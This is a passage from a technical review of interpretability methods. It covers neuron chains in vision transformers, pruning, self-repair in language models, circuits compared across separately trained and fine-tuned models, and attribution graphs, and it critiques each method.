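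The score also doesn't require the neurons in a chain to influence one another. The formula treats F as a function of activations that the researcher sets directly. The gradient for an early neuron therefore leaves out its effect through the later neurons in the chain. By contrast, the chain contribution score of Liu and colleagues is zero if a connection is missing.

### Removing the chosen neurons

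Wang and colleagues found a separate chain for each image and tested it by setting its neurons' activations to zero or doubling them. For comparison, they also removed the most active neuron in each layer and, separately, the chain selected by a version of influence patterns, a method Lu and colleagues developed for BERT. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Average joint score | Remove most active | Remove influence pattern | Remove joint-score chain | Double joint-score chain |
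|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 0.4078 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.6610 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | 1.0086 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B-16 | 0.0095 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | +7.28 |

These results remain valid even though the formula is flawed, because the test doesn't depend on why the researchers picked a neuron. MAE-B-16 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and removing 12 of them lowered its performance by 26.5 points. The joint score also found more influential neurons than the other two methods did in all four models.

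The removal test doesn't show that the 12 neurons work together as a chain, because removing just one of them could cause most of the damage. Removing them one at a time, and then in pairs, would help to settle this.

The gains from doubling are easy to misread because Wang and colleagues used the correct label to choose the neurons: F is the probability of the correct class. Doubling neurons that favor that class pushes the model towards an answer the researchers already had. Choosing the most active neurons requires no label, so some of the joint score's advantage over that method probably comes from using the label.

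The scores are not useful for comparing models. MAE-B-16's average score is 1/43 of ViT-B-16's, but removing its chain reduced accuracy 11 times as much as removing ViT-B-16's.

### Chains for related classes and a keep-only test

To compare image classes, Wang and colleagues counted how often each neuron appeared in the chains for the 50 validation images of a class. They computed the cosine similarity between the counts for two classes, which is 1 if the same neurons appear in the same proportions for both and 0 if the classes have no neurons in common. In the examples they show, classes with similar chains tend to be more closely related in meaning than classes with dissimilar chains. They don't report how strong this tendency is across all 1,000 classes.

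Almost any method would probably show a pattern like this, because related classes contain similar-looking images, which produce similar activations. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (Lyu, Pang and Wang, 2024) traced individual pixels through a convolutional network, a method that has little in common with the joint score. It also found that images of the same class had more consistent pathways than images of different classes.

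The similarities between classes could still help compare two networks. One could compute them for both ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16 and correlate the two tables.

Wang and colleagues also tested the model after keeping only a few neurons. For each class, they used 40 images to find the five neurons in each layer that most often scored highest. They then set all other feed-forward neurons to zero, and the model classified the remaining 10 images with 54.1% accuracy. They conclude that most neurons in vision transformers are redundant.

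The test probably overstates how much the kept neurons can do. The researchers chose which neurons to keep using the true class of each test image, so the choice could reveal the answer. If keeping the "shark" neurons made the model label any image as a shark, it would still get every shark photograph right. Keeping the same neurons for photographs of other things would show whether this happens. The attention modules also stayed intact, so the model was using much more than the five kept neurons per layer.

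Keeping only the five most active neurons in each layer gave 53.2% accuracy, 0.9 points from the result for neurons chosen by joint score. With 10,000 test images, that gap could be sampling error, so the two sets seem to work about equally well on their own. Removing the most active neurons from the three ViT models changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so those models hardly depend on them when the other neurons are present. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the removal test used one neuron per layer for each image and the other test used five per layer for each class.

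### Pruning down to a subnetwork

Pruning searches directly for a small subnetwork that passes the keep-only test. In an early example from a different research group, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, gave every channel of the image classifier VGG-16 a gate, a number that multiplies the channel's output. For each image, they adjusted the gates to minimise

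```
cross-entropy(original prediction, gated prediction) + 0.05 * (sum of all gates)
```

The cross-entropy is lowest when the gated network predicts the same probabilities as the original, and the second term pushes gates towards zero. All gates start at 1. After 30 steps, the method selects the gate values with the lowest loss among those that left the predicted class unchanged. The channels whose gates are above zero form the "critical data routing path", which is a subnetwork in this report's terms.

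On average, the subnetworks contained 13.5% of the channels. Removing the least active channels in batches until the predicted class changed left 88.8% of them. The subnetworks classified 70.79% of the images correctly, the same as the full network. The selection rule guaranteed this match, because the researchers reset every gate to 1 if no setting of the gates preserved the predicted class. The rule didn't guarantee that the correct class would stay among the five most probable, so that figure is more informative. It fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%.

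Wang, Su and colleagues also ran the removal test. In the full network, they switched off the 1% of each subnetwork's channels that had the largest gates, which is 0.13% of all channels. Accuracy fell by 33.84 points. Switching off the whole subnetwork, which is 13.5% of the channels, brought accuracy close to zero, though removing any other 13.5% might do a lot of damage too.

These subnetworks therefore do well on both tests. However, a gate can go above 1, up to 10, so the method can amplify a channel to make up for the missing ones. The subnetwork is then a retuned version of part of the network, and the same channels at their original strength might not be enough.

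### How pruning can find a route the network didn't use

A subnetwork can reproduce an output exactly without having produced it in the full network. Consider this network with one input:

```
p = ReLU(x)      q = ReLU(x)
r = ReLU(p)      s = ReLU(q - p)
y = r + s
```

When x is 1, neurons p, q and r each have an activation of 1, s has an activation of 0, and the output is 1. The output comes through p and r, because p cancels q's effect on s, which keeps s at 0. Switching off p and r leaves only q and s. Nothing then cancels q's effect, so s rises to 1 and the output is still 1.

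The subnetwork of q and s passes the keep-only test as well as the subnetwork of p and r does, and it is the same size. The two subnetworks agree on every input, so more test data wouldn't separate them. They have a Jaccard overlap of zero, even though both come from one network. Two researchers who pruned this network could each find a different subnetwork and wrongly conclude that they had studied networks with different algorithms.

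*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen on a large scale in VGG-16. Its greedy pruning algorithm estimates the effect of removing each neuron as the size of the neuron's activation times its gradient, removes the neurons with the smallest estimated effect, recalculates, and repeats. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they stopped pruning when 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of those neurons had been inactive in the full network on the same image.

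That figure comes from an algorithm that Khakzar and colleagues designed to find such subnetworks. They forbade it to remove inactive neurons, which it would otherwise have removed first. The result proves that the pruning objective permits this kind of solution, but it doesn't describe ordinary pruning. When the 2018 method started its gates at 1, the share of previously inactive neurons was only about 8%. With random starting gates, the subnetworks drifted further from the neurons active in the full network, so the outcome depends on a setting that the 2018 paper didn't discuss.

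They also generated images that maximised the output for the class "fig" using only one subnetwork at a time. With 98% of the neurons excluded, subnetworks chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs. Those chosen by pruning produced what looked like noise, except those from the 2018 method with gates starting at 1.

Khakzar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing neurons by their contribution in the intact network, measured by either activation times gradient or integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. Both methods give an inactive neuron a score of zero. In the small network, either method would select p and r and leave out s.

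Measuring a neuron's contribution against a baseline of zero treats its silence as irrelevant, which is not always right. Suppose a classifier labels an image as a cat partly because its dog neuron doesn't fire. That silence supports the answer when compared with the neuron's average activation, but contributes nothing when compared with zero. Two networks could rely on silence to different extents, and a method with a zero baseline wouldn't detect the difference.

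When Khakzar and colleagues use their subnetworks to find important pixels, they also hold the excluded neurons at their original activations instead of setting them to zero. This prevents inactive neurons from becoming active, and they prove that the reduced network is linear for small changes to the image. But the network still produces its original output on that image whichever neurons they choose, so this version can't test whether the chosen neurons are sufficient on their own.

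### Links between groups of neurons

The tests so far apply to neurons, but a route also includes connections. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) build a circuit of neuron groups for one image class at a time, with a weight on every link. They start at the output for the class and work backwards. They describe each neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most, then look for up to 16 neurons in the previous layer whose removal would change that set of patches the most. Trying every combination would take too long, so they rank the neurons in that layer by integrated gradients and take the top 16.

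A neuron's 50 patches may fall into several clusters, such as petals and insect wings. Cao and colleagues put two neurons in the same group if they have similar clusters, so a neuron with several meanings can belong to more than one group. They scale the scores between neurons so that their sizes add up to 1 for each patch cluster, then add up the scaled scores between two groups' neurons to get the weight of the link between the groups.

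Both tests used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, and 50 randomly chosen classes. Removing the selected neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of random ones. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the selected neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random ones had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones, although the results were less stable when 4 neurons were selected at each step instead of 16.

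Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, because most neurons probably matter little for any one class. The most active neurons would be a harder baseline, since they did well in the vision transformer's keep-only test. The choice of pathway neurons also depends on the class, so keeping those for "bee" might bias the network towards answering "bee".

To test the links, Cao and colleagues removed random sets of neurons from one layer and measured how much the list of patches for a neuron in the next layer changed. They correlated this change with the total size of the removed neurons' scores. When they removed a single neuron, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer they tested and almost perfect in some layers of ResNet50. It fell as they removed more neurons at once, up to 50. Adding up separate scores ignores how neurons interact, so the weight of a link between two large groups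 is less reliable than the weight of a link between two neurons.

One application shows that the removal test is useful by itself. ResNet50 sometimes predicts "bee" for images that are not of bees. Cao and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees, and most of the wrongly labelled images strongly activated the first two. Removing the groups changed the predicted probabilities so drastically that the network no longer predicted "bee", whereas removing random neurons had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that petals and greenery helped to cause the mistakes, even if neither group is enough on its own to produce a prediction of "bee".

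Cao and colleagues build separate circuits for ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. One could match groups across the two circuits by how much their patch lists overlap, just as one could match clusters in Cluster Paths. Comparing the link weights would then show whether matched groups also have matching connections.

### Self-repair

In the small network above, removing p alone also leaves the output at 1, because s becomes active and replaces what r loses. Researchers call it self-repair when other components compensate for a removed one. Self-repair can make a removal test understate how much the network was using the removed component.

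McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model during factual recall caused another to compensate. This self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so makes backups useful. They also found that late feed-forward layers reduce the score of the most likely next token.

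Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual recall to the full range of the models' training text. The compensation was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the removed head's original effect. They attribute part of it, possibly 30%, to rescaling. A language model normalises the sum of its components' outputs before making a prediction, so removing one component can make the others count for more.

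Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component that appears to repair the damage was already working against the removed component, and is not a backup that switches on afterward. Suppose a core neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to the same signal by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. Removing the signal removes both contributions. The later neuron's contribution rises from −2 to 0, which looks like a repair, but the neuron is following the same rule as before. They call such a neuron a counterweight.

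They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer and nearly the same wording. In each model, one or two core neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the core signal by a dose λ:

```
core activation = m + λ * (a - a')/2
```

Here a is the activation on the statement, a′ is the activation on its partner, and m is their midpoint. A dose of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner statement. If a later component is a backup, its contribution should stay flat until the core has lost enough signal and then rise, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change linearly with the dose.

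Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components, mostly individual neurons or similar directions in the weights. They fitted a line to each component's contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and found a reliable slope for 68. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the core's signal on. The lines predicted the contributions at doses of ½ and −½ with a median error of at most 9% of each component's range, but they fail beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off. The proportion of counterweights may not hold for a whole model, because the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

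More than one mechanism may be involved. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads one at a time from the language model Pythia-410M. Other heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, as the counterweight account predicts, but the response of a set of backup heads also grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't reproduce that response, so the backup heads apparently react to the removal through an indirect route. Removing a component can therefore give a different result from cutting one of its connections.

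The dose formula also shows that setting a neuron to zero can give different doses in different networks, which makes removal tests hard to compare. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3, which reverses the signal and triples it. If a neuron in another network has activations of 1 and −1, setting it to zero is a dose of 0, which only removes the signal. The first network may then lose more accuracy because it received a larger dose. This could partly explain why MAE-B-16 lost 26.5 points and ViT-B-16 lost 2.4. Patching in the activation from a matched opposite input avoids this problem because it gives a dose of −1 in both networks.

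Self-repair can distort the comparison even when the doses are equal. If the small network had a second version without q and s, both versions would normally produce their output through p and r, but removing p would bring the output to 0 in the reduced version and leave it at 1 in the original. A researcher who used only the removal test would conclude that p matters in one network and not in the other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deals with this by removing the main circuit first, then finding the components that have become important as a result and adding them to the account of the circuit. In the original network, this would reveal q and s. Holding s at its normal value of 0 while removing p would instead test which route the network uses when nothing is damaged. The output would then fall to 0 in both versions, correctly indicating that they use the same route.

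## Circuits compared between separately trained language models

Attention heads at the same address, such as layer 4, head 6, don't correspond between separately trained models, just as neurons at the same position don't. *LEMON* (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, by how strongly each head shows an attention pattern associated with hallucination, meaning output that the input doesn't support. The correlation between the pattern's strengths at matching addresses was 0.04. For 1,024 unrelated pairs, chance alone would typically give about 0.03 in either direction.

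### Four ways to line up two circuits

A head's role is the job it does, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. Researchers can test the heads of both models for a role, then check whether the heads that pass occupy the same place in both circuits. This method finds only roles that someone has already described, and a loose test can find a role almost anywhere. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered the same three head roles in Qwen3, Llama and Mistral models. But 323 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads had one of these roles, as did 314 of Mistral-7B's, so neither model was likely to lack any of the three.

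A head's attention scores can also be compared directly. They form a table of how strongly each word attends to every other word, so the rows and columns mean the same thing in every model that splits the text the same way. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses these tables to compare heads across models with different random starts. However, two heads with similar tables can copy different information from the words they attend to.

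A second option is to compare depth, usually as a fraction of the model's layers, so that layer 7 of 28 corresponds to layer 8 of 32. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) mapped eight functions onto the layers and heads of several models and found similar maps within the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. Depth alone can show that two models do some work at the same stage, but not that the work is the same.

Matching by concept starts from a fixed list of concepts, like the feature list in the 2019 method. The researcher measures how much circuitry each model uses for each concept and compares the amounts. Two models can use the same amount of circuitry for a concept and still process it differently.

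Finally, one can replace neurons with learned features, as crosscoders do, and match the features by the tokens on which they fire. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) does this for transformers and Mamba, a language model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. It computes the Jaccard overlap between the sets of tokens that activate two features, over 10 million tokens. But features can fire together without doing the same thing. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and a transformer, a functional similarity of 0.23, and only 5% of features transferable. The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but 5% is low for models with such similar activations.

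### One task across training and model size

The circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* found in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John", and the name-mover heads then copy "Mary".

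*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for this circuit in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. The researchers used gradients to estimate how important each connection was, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

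Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that role late in training just as a head in a later layer gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

The roles and the algorithm lasted longer. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step the expected heads account for by comparing the effect of ablating those heads with that of ablating everything that could feed the same step. If ablating all the heads before the name movers lowers the score by 4, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 3, the S-inhibition heads account for 75% of that step. These percentages were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They didn't change dramatically when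 individual heads changed roles, and were also high in the larger models.

Pythia-160m's circuit lacked duplicate-token heads, which the larger models had. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words already in the text, hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia.

The number of components in a circuit also grew with model size, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the task. If these were calculated from all six Pythia models in the range, a correlation would need to be at least about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the 0.90 would qualify.

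The stability over training is weaker evidence about separate models than the stability over size, because checkpoints of one model share a history. Even the models of different sizes share their data and general design. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models from different families on the same task and found less agreement. The most damaging heads to ablate were name movers in GPT-2 small and OLMoE 1B-7B, S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B, and previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, even though the three newer models all preferred the right name almost 100% of the time. The paper concludes that researchers should derive the circuit separately for each model.

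These results may be compatible with a shared algorithm. In the GPT-2 circuit, previous-token heads feed the induction heads, so both belong to the same sequence of steps. Which step is most damaging to ablate depends on how many backups each step has, so a model with spare name movers could appear to rely mainly on an earlier step.

Some differences between circuits also come from the search itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched five Pythia models three times under each of five input conditions. Of the connections that appeared under all five conditions, 57% to 82% turned up in all three searches, compared with 1% of those specific to one condition. A difference between two models in condition-specific connections may be just noise.

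### A model and its fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuned copies of a model start with the same weights, so corresponding heads can stay at the same layer and index. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with a question such as "Box F contains the". They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions. They set all other heads to their average activations and left the feed-forward layers intact.

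| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 to 0.01, which is an easy baseline to beat. Naming one of the seven objects at random would score 0.14, so the random circuits must have left the model unable to name any of them reliably.

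When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, which roughly included the 72 in Llama's circuit. Fine-tuning had kept the old heads and added others. If the inclusion were exact, the Jaccard overlap with Llama's circuit would be 72/175, or 0.41. Someone who saw only that number might think fine-tuning had replaced most of the circuit.

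The heads also kept the same roles. One group detects the position of the right object in the list, a second transmits that position to the end of the prompt, and a third fetches the object at that position. To test this, the researchers patched in activations from a second prompt in which the queried object had a different position. The models then tended to name the object at that other position in the original list, so they were tracking the object by its position. A fourth group appears to read the structure of the sentences, but the only evidence for this is its attention pattern.

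Prakash and colleagues then copied the activations of selected heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama on the same prompt. Replacing the outputs of the fetching heads raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. They attribute the improvement mainly to the fetching step, but the copied activations also include the effects of every earlier step in the fine-tuned model, so better position detection alone could produce the same result. The method also requires both models to represent information in the same directions, which separately trained models generally don't.

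*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning added components mostly in the middle and later layers of a circuit and changed connections mostly in the middle layers. The paper kept the top 5% of connections by score before and after training, so each connection that entered the circuit displaced another, even if the displaced connection was no weaker than before.

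Shared heads may also not be evidence of a shared algorithm, since some heads may be necessary for almost every task. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and ARC (a set of science questions), while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. The patching of positions defends Prakash and colleagues' conclusion against this objection better than the faithfulness scores do, because it tests what the heads transmit.

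### Two code models and two programming languages

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two models with no shared training history, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. It measured 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts in both models, including grammatical constructs such as loops, as well as built-in functions and types. Testing both languages in both models can separate differences between the languages from differences between the models.

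For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that use it in working code and "checker" prompts that contain the same keyword elsewhere, such as in a comment or a variable name. There were 50 prompts for each combination of a concept and a context. A neuron counts as active if its activation at the last token is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Let A be the set of neurons active on all of a concept's code prompts, and B the corresponding set for its checker prompts. The main measure is the concept fraction:

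```
concept fraction = (neurons in A but not in B) / (neurons in A)
```

If 200 neurons fire on every `for` loop, and 150 of them also fire when "for" appears in a comment, the fraction that doesn't fire on the comment is 50/200 = 0.25. Wilam calls these sets circuits, but they are closer to co-firing groups because they are selected by consistent firing rather than by intervention.

| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek |
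|---|---|---|
| Mean concept fraction, Python | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Mean concept fraction, Rust | 0.215 | 0.201 |
| Layer where the fraction peaks, Python | about 19 of 28 | 6–7 of 32 |
| Layer where the fraction peaks, Rust | about 17 of 28 | 6–7 of 32 |
| Early circuit size relative to late, six Python keywords | 0.73–0.90 | 0.05–0.11 |
| Mean neuron sharing between Python and Rust | 0.199 | 0.387 |

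Largely the same concepts get circuits across the models. Spearman's rank correlation between the models' concept fractions was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get circuits, but that where a circuit is and how it grows depend on the model.

The Python correlation may reflect a single broad division between built-ins and other concepts. Of the 58 Python concepts, 34 are built-in functions and types, which had low average fractions in both models (0.024 and 0.060). If all 34 scored below the other 24 in both models, and the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would be 0.73, higher than the observed one. The Rust result is better evidence of detailed agreement, because its group averages are much closer together. The shared prompts could still produce some of this agreement, because a concept will tend to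 score high in any model if its code prompts look very different from its checker prompts. Testing an untrained copy of each model would give a baseline for this effect.

Qwen's fractions peak much deeper in the network than DeepSeek's, at 61% to 68% of the way through compared with about 20%. Wilam reports a gap of 12 to 13 layers for both languages, but the peaks listed for Rust are only 10 or 11 layers apart.

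DeepSeek's early peak in the fraction of active neurons that are concept-specific may partly come from dividing by small numbers. For six Python keywords, including `import`, `break` and `pass`, its circuits are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12. If an early layer had five active neurons and two were concept-specific, the fraction would be 0.4, while 200 out of 1,000 in a later layer would give 0.2. The fraction would then peak in the early layer even though nearly all the concept-specific neurons were in the later one.

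Growth differs most clearly for the same six keywords. Qwen's circuits for them spike sharply at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's grow smoothly from about layer 10. But when Wilam sorted concepts into types by how their circuits change across layers, 88.6% of the assignments for Python and 85.1% for Rust matched between the models. (Neither percentage gives a whole number of the 58 or 57 concepts, so these figures must use a different count.) The difference in growth may therefore be concentrated in a few keywords.

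All of these results depend on the fixed threshold of 0.5. Models of this type normalise the input to each layer, so multiplying everything the layers pass on by five would leave the predictions almost unchanged. But it would change Wilam's measurement in the same way as lowering the threshold to 0.1, where the concept fractions were close to zero. Circuit sizes can therefore differ between models, or between layers, just because one has larger typical activations. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical size before applying the threshold would make the comparison fairer.

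Wilam also tested whether each model uses the same neurons for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops or imports. DeepSeek passed a 10% threshold for sharing on all seven pairs of constructs, and Qwen passed it on all but function definitions. Pairs with more sharing in one model tended to have more in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.79. DeepSeek's sharing was on average 1.94 times as high as Qwen's, though this ratio isn't adjusted for chance overlap.

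In Qwen alone, nine Rust keywords related to types and traits (traits specify what a type can do) had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.535 in layer 14, compared with 0.112 for random groups of nine. This overlap is high, but the reported p < 0.001 is too favorable because clustering the same data had suggested the group.

### Wilam's ablation and probe checks

To test whether the concept-specific neurons matter, Wilam set them to zero in one layer of Qwen at a time, for Python only. The table shows the change in the log probability of the target token on code prompts relative to checker prompts, at the layer with the largest effect. A negative number means the ablation hurt prediction more for real uses of the construct than for mere mentions of its keyword.

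| Concept | Neurons removed | Concept-specific neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| Try | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| While | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| Assert | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| Function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| For | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| Break | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts the first four as clear passes, the next two as marginal and `break` as a failure. The effects are small. A value of −0.054 means the probability fell about 5% further on code prompts. Removing random neurons changed the result by up to 0.066 in either direction, more than any concept-specific set did. `import` is probably the most convincing case, because removing 72 random neurons had little effect there. Repeating the random ablation many times for each concept would show how unusual these results are.

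Linear probes for 24 Python concepts told code prompts from checker prompts with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy in every layer of Qwen. The information is therefore present from the earliest layers, before the late peak in concept fraction. Pairs of concepts with similar probes also tended to have overlapping sets of neurons, with a correlation of up to 0.645. Neither check covers DeepSeek, so they support the measurement in one of the four combinations but not the comparison between models.

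The study's biggest limit is that it compares only two models. Qwen and DeepSeek differ in design, training data and random start, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these. Wilam describes the differences as two coherent "processing styles", late and sharp in Qwen and early and smooth in DeepSeek, though any set of differences between two models can be described as two styles. A third model would make the idea testable, as Wilam says. If the styles are coherent, a model with an early peak should also have smoother growth and more sharing between languages.

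### Tracing learned features with attribution graphs

Attribution graphs describe a circuit in terms of learned features instead of heads or neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current method, developed at Anthropic. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and having many active features.

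Substituting these features for the feed-forward neurons gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of prompts chosen from those the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The result matches the original's output exactly, but this is guaranteed by construction, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that it holds only for that prompt. The connection from one feature to another has the weight

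```
edge = activation of source feature * weight from source to target
```

The incoming edges add up to the target feature's input. Suppose a "Dallas" feature contributes 1.0 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature contributes 0.3 and an error node contributes 0.2. The total is 1.5, of which the graph can't explain 0.2. Finally, the researchers prune the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour.

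Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated "Texas" features before answering "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated "California" features instead, the original model answered "Sacramento". Such interventions are necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer through different steps.

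Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases. Comparing two models on a prompt requires a useful graph for both. If each model had a useful graph for a quarter of prompts, independently of the other, both would have one for about 6% of prompts.

Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed are a problem for comparing the circuits described earlier. S-inhibition heads change where name movers attend, so such a graph would show "Mary" being copied but not why the model copied it rather than "John". It would also leave out how the position signal in Llama directs the fetching heads.

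Cross-layer features can also hide steps. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested cross-layer transcoders on a small logical model with a known circuit and found that they could turn a sequence of steps into a sum of single steps. For example, if p = ReLU(x) and r = ReLU(p), one feature that fires on x can write both outputs, so the graph shows one step instead of two. The penalty on active features encourages this. The post also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest a very different circuit from cross-layer ones for the same behaviour. A comparison should therefore use the same kind of transcoder for both models, and preferably repeat the analysis with another kind.

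Lindsey and colleagues found a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the language-independent ones more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of notes on the paper, reports that the proportion of features shared across human languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. Each proportion describes one model, so comparing them doesn't require matching features between the models. The comparison also doesn't show that the two models have the same language-independent features, and the proportions may depend on how well each dictionary captures its model.

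In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in later layers. Researchers who train their own models can vary the data deliberately, which isn't possible when comparing finished models from different companies.

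*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained to reason step by step. Its features describe only what this training changed, and its graphs connect them through the base model's feed-forward layers. In graphs for the word "Wait", which the reasoning model uses when it reconsiders an answer, the new features relied on representations already in the base model. This agrees with Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning builds on existing circuits.

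### The findings by level of description

The table arranges the main results by what researchers compared and how the models were related.

| Level | Same model after more training | Different sizes | Different designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual heads | Often kept in fine-tuning, but can change roles in pretraining | No shared addresses | No agreement by address |
| Roles | Same | Mostly the same | Same types found, but their importance differs |
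| Algorithm | Same on the two tasks studied | Same main steps on the name task | Unsettled |
| Depth and growth | Fine-tuning changes mostly middle and later layers | Similar maps within families | Very different in the two code models |
| Concepts | Not compared | Not compared | Moderate agreement on ranking |
| Learned features | Base model's representations reused | More language-independent circuits in the larger model | Few transfer between Mamba and a transformer |

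Agreement is easier to find at the level of roles and algorithms, partly because these descriptions leave out so much detail. Almost any model that solves the John and Mary task must somehow detect the repeated name, avoid it and produce the other one. Finding those three steps in two models is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than finding that both track boxed objects by position, since a model could have tracked them by label instead. A more demanding test would use one model's circuit to predict the effect of an intervention in another, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with flattery.

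## Small networks with known algorithms and proofs of non-uniqueness

Small networks trained on a mathematical task can provide the ground truth that language models lack. Researchers can run them on every possible input, know the right answer to each, and often work out the calculation from the weights. If researchers still disagree about whether two such networks use the same algorithm, it is probably because they define "the same" differently, not because they lack data.

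### Two ways to add on a circle

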